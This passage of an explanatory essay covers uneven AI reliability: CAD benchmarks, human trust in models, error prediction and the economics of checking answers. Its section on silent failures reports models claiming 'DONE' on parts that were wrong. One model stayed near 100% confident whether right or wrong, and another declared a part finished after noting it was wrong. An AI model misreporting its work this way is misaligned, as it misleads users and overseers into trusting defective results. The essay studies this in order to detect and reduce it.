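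A model can also choose the right type of joint but get its size wrong. In a mortise-and-tenon joint, a tongue on one piece fits into a socket in another, and the clearance is the width of the socket minus the width of the tongue. GPT-5.5 had the second-best score for connection types, but its clearances were off by 0.475 mm on average, the largest error of any model with a measured value. If a design called for a clearance of 0.3 mm, a clearance 0.475 mm too small would make the socket 0.175 mm narrower than the tongue. GPT-5.5 also tended to get the number and diameter of holes right but made some too shallow.

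These averages include only joints that the software could find and measure, so a model that makes only a few simple joints can have a small average error. That probably explains why MiniMax-M2.7, which passed under 5% of the designs, had the smallest error. *MUSE* doesn't count orientation errors separately, so its results don't show how many of Astra's 45 failures involve a piece that faces the wrong way.

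In the *ASSEMCAD* experiments, the gap between programs that ran and programs that were correct was even larger. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote programs that ran for 85% of 120 assemblies, but a language model judge found the intended structure in fewer than 1%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 79% and 67%. Two strong models are unlikely to differ that much in spatial ability, so the judge may have penalised a habit of Claude's, such as merging all the components into one solid. When Claude had to list the parts and their connections before creating any geometry, the share with the right structure rose to 82.5%.

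Engineers who tried earlier models described similar problems. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who had worked in manufacturing, asked models to plan how to machine a simple brass part and described the results in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025). Most of the models got the part's shape wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the shape more accurately, but its plans didn't account for physical problems, such as a slender part vibrating under the cutting tool. Models have since become much better at writing design programs, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra shows, but *MUSE* can't show whether their workshop advice has improved as much, because nobody built its designs.

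### When a model can see the screen

Models do poorly at 3D design even when they can see their work on screen, which suggests that not seeing it is only part of the problem. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source design program. The agents received screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard. The best one completed 17.5% of the tasks, compared with 87.0% for a human expert.

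The weaker agents often failed before producing a valid file. The stronger ones more often produced a file that broke a requirement on its structure, its geometry or how it was built. In one task, the models' results looked much like the triangular prism the instructions called for but failed the checks on the saved file.

These results show that screenshots aren't enough, but they don't measure spatial understanding alone. An agent in FreeCAD also has to find commands in menus, click the right edge and keep track of dozens of steps. METR found that models were far behind on computer use in general, so much of the gap may have little to do with three-dimensional shapes. The checks also cover how the agent built the part, so a part with the right shape can still fail.

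### Reporting a wrong part as finished

A silent failure, in which the result looks valid and the model reports it as finished, may cost much more than a crash, because the user may not find out until someone has made the part. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) measured how often silent failures happen.

The study used 13 tasks with 122 automatic checks. Most of the tasks ask for a single part, such as a washer, a stepped shaft or a plate with four holes, and two ask for a change to existing code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for 156 attempts per condition. To report that it had met all the requirements, a model had to write "DONE" and state its confidence.

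In the single-shot condition, a model wrote one program without feedback. In the tool-use condition, software ran the program and returned measurements of the part, including its overall size, its volume, its centre of mass and the position and length of every cylindrical surface. The software didn't identify which values were wrong, so the model had to compare them with the specification. If a model wrote "DONE" next to new code, the software rejected the claim until the model had received measurements of the part that code produced. In the third condition, the same model planned the part, wrote the code and checked the measurements in three separate roles.

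| Result | Single-shot | Tool use with the rule | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Attempts claimed as finished | 98.1% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Silent failures | 14.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Claims that were right | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

The single-shot models claimed to be finished on 153 of 156 attempts, and 55 of those claims were wrong. In 33 of the 55 cases the model produced no valid solid, which a user would notice on opening the file. The other 22 were silent failures. Requiring measurement before a model could claim to be finished reduced the silent failures to 5.

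The separate checker was about as good at preventing silent failures, but it made the process less productive. It held back 11 correct parts, and 53 attempts never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the coder received the checker's comments instead of the raw output.

In the single-shot condition, the models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 97%, although fewer than two-thirds of the parts were correct. With the measurement rule, Haiku and DeepSeek were much better at giving lower confidence to the parts they got wrong, and Sonnet had no failures. Qwen's confidence stayed at or near 100% whether its part was right or wrong.

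### Whether the rule or the measurements made the difference

The tool-use condition adds both measurements and a rule about claiming to be finished to the single-shot condition. To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues ran another 156 attempts in which the models could get the same measurements, but the software accepted "DONE" alongside unmeasured code. The tool-use instructions already told models to review the measurements before claiming to be finished, so this change removed only the enforcement.

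Without enforcement, the share of correct claims fell from 96.0% to 67.6%, and the share of correct parts fell from 77.6% to 64.1%, the same as the single-shot level. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, but this rise alone is only marginally significant (p = 0.056), and Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with two silent failures with the rule and none without it. The evidence for the rule therefore rests mainly on the accuracy of the claims, where chance is not a plausible explanation. Two of the four models took the additional test three months after the original one, one of them through a different service, which could have affected the results slightly.

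Rodrigues and colleagues credit the rule more than the feedback. They are right that offering measurements achieved little when a model could finish without reading them. But they did not test the rule without the measurements, and it would have had nothing to enforce. The result is better evidence that models need to receive the measurements before they finish than that the measurements are unimportant.

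Even then, a model can fail to act on what it reads. DeepSeek made a bushing, a sleeve that lines a hole, whose 20 mm bore went only 15 mm into a 30 mm part. The measurements showed this, and DeepSeek wrote in its last reply that the bore was half the required length, but it still answered "DONE" with a confidence of 60%.

### How far to trust the silent-failure rates

The 95% interval for the single-shot rate is wide, from 5.8% to 24.4%, because there are only 13 tasks. One task, an L-shaped bracket, is ambiguous because the stated depth of its base may or may not include the upright wall. It produced 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three conditions. Without it, the rates would be 11.1% for single-shot attempts, 1.4% for tool use and zero for the checker, so the ambiguity inflates the rates but doesn't explain the difference between conditions.

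Automatic checks, however exact, find only the kinds of error that someone thought to measure. The original checks in this study confirmed that a hole existed but not always how deep it was, so they passed a plate in which Haiku had made holes 5 mm deep in 8 mm of material. Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the checks during the study and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, and 17 of those were silent failures.

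A practising engineer also judged 81 of the parts without knowing the automatic verdicts. Excluding the bracket, the engineer disagreed with the automatic verdict on 4 of 62 parts, accepting all four. Three of these had counted as silent failures. The engineer is a co-author, so an outside judge would be more convincing. The errors were mostly large. Halving every tolerance changed no verdict, so the failed parts were not just slightly outside the limits.

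Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that a machinist or an inspector would catch some of these parts. But they point out that some workshops send the computer model straight to the machine and then check the finished part against the same model, so the inspection would miss the error. Inspection elsewhere may find it, but only after someone has paid for the material and the work.

The models also varied between attempts. Across the three conditions, a model solved a task at least once in three attempts in 81.4% of cases, and all three times in 53.8%. So in more than a quarter of cases, the same model got the same simple part right on one attempt and wrong on another.

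The study tested neither assemblies nor the strongest current models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four, was silently wrong on 10% of its single-shot attempts and on none under the rule, so a flagship model might well have few such failures on parts this simple. The instructions also told models to place each part's main axis along positive z, the easiest orientation, which avoids most of the trouble with other planes.

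### What causes the errors

Three explanations fit a missing hole or a part on its side: the model can't see the result, the library's sign conventions are arbitrary, or the model has had too little practice with such parts.

The best-supported claim is that feedback on the result matters. Models made correct parts more often when they had to read measurements first. For the phantom bore, those measurements would have shown a volume 283 cubic millimetres too large and no cylindrical surface where the hole should be. However, none of these studies compares a model that gets a picture of its own part with the same model without one. Zhang and colleagues added pictures to their editing instructions, and for three of four models the scores changed by no more than two percentage points. But those pictures showed the part before the edit, so they couldn't reveal a mistake in the result.

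Training data also matters, at least for shape. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model with 2 billion weights, on their own collection. Its overlap score for reproducing parts from pictures rose from almost zero to about 0.75, while GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.20 and 0.28. The pictures therefore contained enough information for even a small model to do far better than the leading ones.

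The comparison favours the small model, because the same software generated its training and test parts. When Zhang and colleagues left ten families of parts out of the training, the model scored 0.46 on those families, compared with 0.76 when the training included them. The scores don't show how much of this improvement came from better shapes and how much from learning which way the generator usually places each family.

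The sign convention is the least tested explanation. It accounts exactly for the phantom bore, but nobody has published how often models make that error. The preference for the XY plane is a different problem, since it affects YZ about as much as XZ. The two could reinforce each other, because a model that has seen mostly XY examples would have little practice with the one common plane that faces in the negative direction.

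A direct test would be to ask the models for the same hole on "XZ", on "ZX", and on "XZ" with a reminder in the prompt that the plane faces negative y. If the reminder removed most of the errors, that would suggest the models could work out the geometry and had only the convention wrong. If the errors continued, that would suggest the models had trouble keeping track of where the pieces are.

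## How people predict and catch the errors

Users can catch some errors by checking a model's work, such as by measuring a part and finding that a hole is missing, but they can't check everything. They have to choose which tasks to give the model and which answers to check. They mostly rely on the intuition they use to judge other people, which can fail when a model's abilities are uneven.

### What people infer from one answer

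In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) used a survey to study how people who have seen a model answer one question form beliefs about whether it would get another one right. They call this the "human generalization function".

A better model can give worse results if its successes lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get only correct answers. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If the questions then come equally from the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, although it does at least as well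 as the first model on every question.

In the survey, people recruited online first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name a particular model, and its questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to arithmetic. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later questions. They collected 18,972 responses.

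People revised their estimates in fairly predictable ways. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether people would revise their estimates. A baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to failure than to success. The average predicted probability of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

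Vafa and colleagues then tested how well these beliefs matched the real abilities of eight models. In their score for a single question, y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will, as estimated by BERT:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The factor α sets how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. It also implies a threshold for how sure a person should be before relying on the model, α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table gives the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for three of the models.

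| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the differences at 99% are tiny and come from only 500 sampled pairs. Wrong answers carry nearly all the weight at that threshold, so the scores mean that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca almost the same.

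An evenly capable model could also produce this result, because any model that is right more often will raise people's expectations, including for the questions it still gets wrong. The individual cases are better evidence that unevenness misleads people. For example, seeing a model solve an economics problem made people more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, but Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

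### What misplaced trust costs

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the source of that phrase, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues measured how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 management consultants, only some of whom could use it. On tasks within the model's abilities, it improved their performance by as much as 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*. On a task outside those abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who worked without it.

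Consultants who ignored the model would have done as well as the group without it, so the drop means that its answers misled some people who would otherwise have been right. But the researchers chose that task because it lay outside the model's abilities. The 19 points therefore measure how much harm using the model on such a task can do, not how often such tasks come up.

### Whether easy tasks are safe

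A cautious user might give a model only easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this works. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography questions, science questions, and practical jobs such as turning a patient's notes into an alphabetical list of drugs. They used 15 wordings for each kind.

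Researchers graded questions by features that make them look hard to people, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. These grades were a useful guide on average, since the models were less accurate on harder questions. But the models also made errors on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on them, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one near-exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

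The errors also became harder to notice. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which a user would see immediately. Models further trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead. People in the study who judged the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered hard. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because those answers are simple to check.

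Vafa, Dell'Acqua and the Nature team all tested models that are now old, and the Nature study left out models that reason at length or use tools. The Nature team also collected examples of similar failures in o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes and don't give an error rate. On Humanity's First Exam, the best newer models got nearly all the elementary questions right but failed repeatedly on a few families of questions. Models are therefore probably much more reliable on easy tasks than they were in 2024, although they still fail some that look easy. People's expectations may have changed too, now that many have used these models for years.

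### Rating what a question demands

How hard people find a question helps predict whether a model will get it wrong, but a single difficulty score combines many different demands. A large model may have the specialised knowledge that makes one question hard for people but lack the spatial reasoning that makes another hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) separate these demands and compare each one with the model's ability to meet it.

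Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another covers how unusual the question is, because a common question may have appeared in the model's training data. The last covers volume, the amount of work involved. Getting ten sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take more mathematical ability. They also rated how hard the answer is to guess, which affects the score but is not a demand on ability.

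GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For example, one question might be where Sally will look for a marble if she left it in a basket and didn't see Anne move it to a box. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues then had 15 models answer all the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. They counted only questions whose other demands were no higher than the level they were measuring, to keep those demands from distorting the result.

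Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing abilities with demands therefore gives both a prediction and a reason for it. A model with an ability of 4 on a scale still fails about half the questions at level 4, so its answers are reliable only well below that level.

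To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It takes a question's 19 ratings and estimates the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Each model needs its own forest, trained on questions for which that model's results are known.

### Predicting failure from the question's text

Developers can also train a predictor directly on the text of past questions, without the ratings. They run a model on thousands of questions, mark its answers, and train a second model to predict from a question alone whether the first will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues built two such predictors for comparison. One used a standard way of turning words into numbers, and the other was a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, trained further for this task.

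They used AUC to measure how well each predictor separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | much lower |
| Word-based numbers | 0.81 | 0.74 | much lower |

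On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the trained Llama, although training took 300 hours on one graphics processor for Llama and four seconds for the forest, not counting the time to rate the questions. On unfamiliar questions, the ratings were clearly better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the text-based predictors had learned superficial features of particular benchmarks, which would be the same kind of shortcut that causes errors in language models.

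An AUC of 0.84 is useful but far from perfect. OpenAI's o1 got about 16% of the questions wrong, and the forest's AUC for it was 0.85. If the forest's scores for o1's right and wrong answers both follow normal curves with the same spread, flagging the 14 riskiest questions in every 100 would catch half of the errors. About 9% of the other 86 answers would still be wrong. A firm can use these predictions to decide which questions to send to a person or a stronger model, but not to certify the remaining answers as correct.

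The results on new benchmarks matter most for users, because their tasks seldom resemble a benchmark. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Zhou and colleagues think it would help to cover a wider range of demands and add more questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. The most accurate model they tested was o1, which has long been overtaken, so it is unclear how well the method works for today's flagship models.

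Even with more data, the method would still make the same prediction for any two questions with the same ratings, so it can't anticipate a failure that depends on a detail outside the scales, such as how a tokenizer splits a word. It is better suited to predicting unevenness between domains than between near-identical tasks. The scales also cover only text, so they can't predict errors in reading clocks or counting objects in a picture.

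In *Scales++* (2025), other researchers use GPT-4o's ratings on the scales to choose small sets of test questions, so that evaluation costs less. This doesn't confirm how well the ratings predict errors.

### The model's own confidence

It is very easy to ask a model how sure it is of an answer. Its stated confidence is useful if the model is well calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To test this, a user can collect a few hundred answers with stated confidence, mark them, group them by confidence and compare each group's stated confidence with its accuracy. If a model gets only 70 right out of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

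Users can adjust for consistent overconfidence by learning to read 90% as 70%. Overconfidence is a worse problem when a model's confidence is equally high for right and wrong answers, as Qwen3.7-Max's was in the CAD tests. Two other models gave more informative confidence once they had to read measurements, so stated confidence may be more useful after a model has received some outside evidence.

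The Nature study notes that training on human preferences can also damage calibration, making a model's confidence a weaker signal of whether its answer is right. The study gives this as one reason to use how hard people find a task as an alternative signal. People who choose between replies may prefer the one that sounds sure, and training would then reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

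A useful predictor must be well calibrated and must also separate the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. A predictor that gave every o1 answer an 84% chance of being right would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The demand ratings did well on both counts on familiar tasks, where predicted and actual success differed by about one percentage point on average. On new benchmarks the gap grew to about four points.

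### A model of hidden unevenness

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a mathematical model to work out how much users lose by not knowing where an AI system is reliable. The model places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between neighboring points. The true answers drift randomly between those points, so the AI is most likely to be far off in the middle of a wide gap.

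For a task at position x, in a gap between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is 1 in the middle of a gap of length 4 and 0.25 in the middle of a gap of length 1. Its average over a whole gap is the gap's length divided by 6.

Users' tasks fall in the wide gaps between the AI's known points more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the tasks to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the span under a person crossing it averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the AI's known points are scattered at random with an average of λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a task averages 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what it would be if every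 task fell in a gap of average length.

Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and subtracts σ²/q for error, where q is the user's tolerance. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. A user who can't see σ² for a particular task must rely on the AI for everything or nothing, and gains from it only if q is greater than 1/(3λ). A user who can see σ² relies on the AI only where σ² is below q, and so always gains something. When q equals 1/(3λ), Gans's formula gives an average gain of zero for the first user and about 0.34 for the second. The second user's gain is about a third of the value of a perfect AI and comes entirely from knowing when to rely on the AI.

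The model also explains how surprising failures could persist as AI improves. Doubling the number of random points turns spans of 2 and 8 metres into spans of 1 and 4, and a user still spends 80% of the distance in the longer ones. The errors shrink, but their relative unevenness stays the same. This assumes that new knowledge lands at random. If developers instead spread the same number of points evenly, the expected error would fall by half. Developers aim some training at known weaknesses, so real systems may become smoother than the model implies.

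Gans supports the argument with mathematics, not measurements of real systems. The doubling of the error also depends on a naive comparison that counts every gap equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks at random from a user's own work would give long gaps the right weight. The model matters most in practice for public benchmarks, most of which don't sample this way.

### The same score for different work

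In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans argues that an organisation will get more errors than the benchmark suggests if it mostly uses a system for the tasks it handles worst. Suppose a system gets 98% of invoices right and 82% of contracts, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. Its score is 90%. A firm whose work is 20% invoices and 80% contracts will get

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%

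The difference looks small, but the error rate rises from 10% to 14.8%, so the firm has to deal with nearly half as many errors again. (The figures here and in the next example are invented.)

The task mix can also reverse a ranking. A rival system that gets 91% of invoices and 87% of contracts right scores 89% on the benchmark, one point below the other system. But it would get 87.8% of this firm's tasks right, making it clearly the better choice. The firm can work this out only if it knows the separate scores for invoices and contracts, so Gans recommends that providers report results by category. The firm also needs to know its own mix of tasks, which may require an audit before it commits to a system.

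### When a check is worth its cost

Once a firm has an error rate for its own tasks, it can decide which answers to check. A check is worth its cost if

p × L × d > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, d is the chance that the check finds it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an uncaught error costs $500, a check finds 90% of errors and each check costs $8. If 3% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.03 × 500 × 0.9, or $13.50, so it is worth doing. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $4.50 and isn't. The break-even error rate is about 1.8%.

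The rule shows why it helps to predict errors. Suppose half of a firm's answers have a 3% error rate, the other half have a 1% rate, and the firm knows only that the average is 2%. Checking an answer then saves $9 on average and costs $8, so the firm checks everything and gains $1 per answer. If it could tell the two halves apart, it would check only the riskier half and gain $5.50 on each of those answers, an average of $2.75 across all answers. Better prediction nearly triples the net gain from checking, even though the model is no more accurate.

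It is easy to overestimate how likely a reviewer is to catch an error, as the Nature study showed when people accepted wrong answers. If a tired reviewer catches only half of the errors, a check at a 3% error rate saves $7.50 on average and is no longer worth its $8 cost. Each error still costs the firm just as much, so it needs a better check or a different way of doing the task.

The rule leaves out some costs. If correcting an error costs $100, catching it saves only $400. At a 3% error rate, the check would then save an average of $10.80 per answer, which is still more than the $8 it costs. If the check misses one error in ten, the missed errors add an average of $1.50 per answer. Together with the check, that comes to $9.50 per answer, not counting the model, so a person who can do the task reliably for less is the better choice. Average costs are also a poor guide if a single error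 could kill someone or bankrupt the firm.

### Tests on one's own tasks

The rule needs an error rate, and the best way to get one is to test the system on a random sample of the user's own work. The sample has to be fairly large, because a system with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 100 answers in a row right. Even a perfect result on 100 tasks therefore barely rules out an error rate of 3%. To be equally sure that the rate is below the 1.8% break-even point, the firm would need about 170 correct answers in a row.

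Firms should test the product they will use, with the same tools and settings, because a product may pass some questions to a weaker model. They should test again after an update, since a new version can have different weaknesses. The support for this advice is mostly arithmetic and indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions became less accurate on new benchmarks, which is a reason not to trust results from someone else's tasks. Neither they nor Gans measured whether firms that run their own tests end up with fewer errors.

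### Repeated runs and changed questions

If a question has only one right answer and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. GPT-5 got the car-wash question right in seven of ten runs. If its runs are independent, three of them would disagree about 63% of the time, which would warn the user. But 33 of the 53 models in that test never got it right in ten runs, and repeating the question would have made their wrong answer look more certain. Agreement between runs is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is right than disagreement is that an answer is wrong. The clustered errors on Humanity's First Exam also suggest this.

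Rewording a question can reveal errors that depend on its phrasing. The Nature study found that models with further training were less sensitive to wording than earlier ones, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty. It also found that wordings that work well on hard questions can produce more errors on easy ones.

A more demanding test changes a detail that should change the answer. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash to clean their car can ask again about going there to buy a gift card. If the model gives the same answer both times, it probably isn't using the purpose of the trip. Li and colleagues used paired questions like these and found errors that rewording might have missed, because a model that follows a wrong rule can give the same answer to every rewording.

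There is good evidence that models' answers vary between runs and wordings, and that changing the questions reveals weaknesses. To learn how many errors these methods catch in ordinary work, researchers would need to follow users and count the mistakes that reached their customers. Until a firm has such figures for its own work, it should treat the methods as an easy source of warnings, not as proof that an answer is right.

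### Outside measurements and second models

The best-supported practice is to check the result with something other than a language model. In the CAD tests, models' claims to be finished were right far more often when the models had to receive measurements of the part first. Measurements help because they don't depend on how plausible the model's explanation sounds, and the same is true of running a program or adding up a column in a spreadsheet. The main weakness is that such a check finds only the kinds of errors it was designed for.

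People in the Nature study caught errors best where checking was simple. They could judge anagrams well, for example, because they only had to compare the letters. This suggests that it helps to ask for answers in a form that is easy to check. A user who asks for a total can also request the individual amounts, and one who asks what a contract says can request the exact sentence and look for it in the document.

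A second language model is a weaker check than it seems, because models often make the same errors and tend to approve bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. It can still be worth using because it costs so little. If an undetected error costs $500 and only 1% of answers are wrong, a check that catches 60% of errors saves an average of $3 per answer and costs 10 cents. Adding more models helps less than adding independent checks would. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would leave 16% of them undetected, but 40% remain if the second check misses everything the first one misses.
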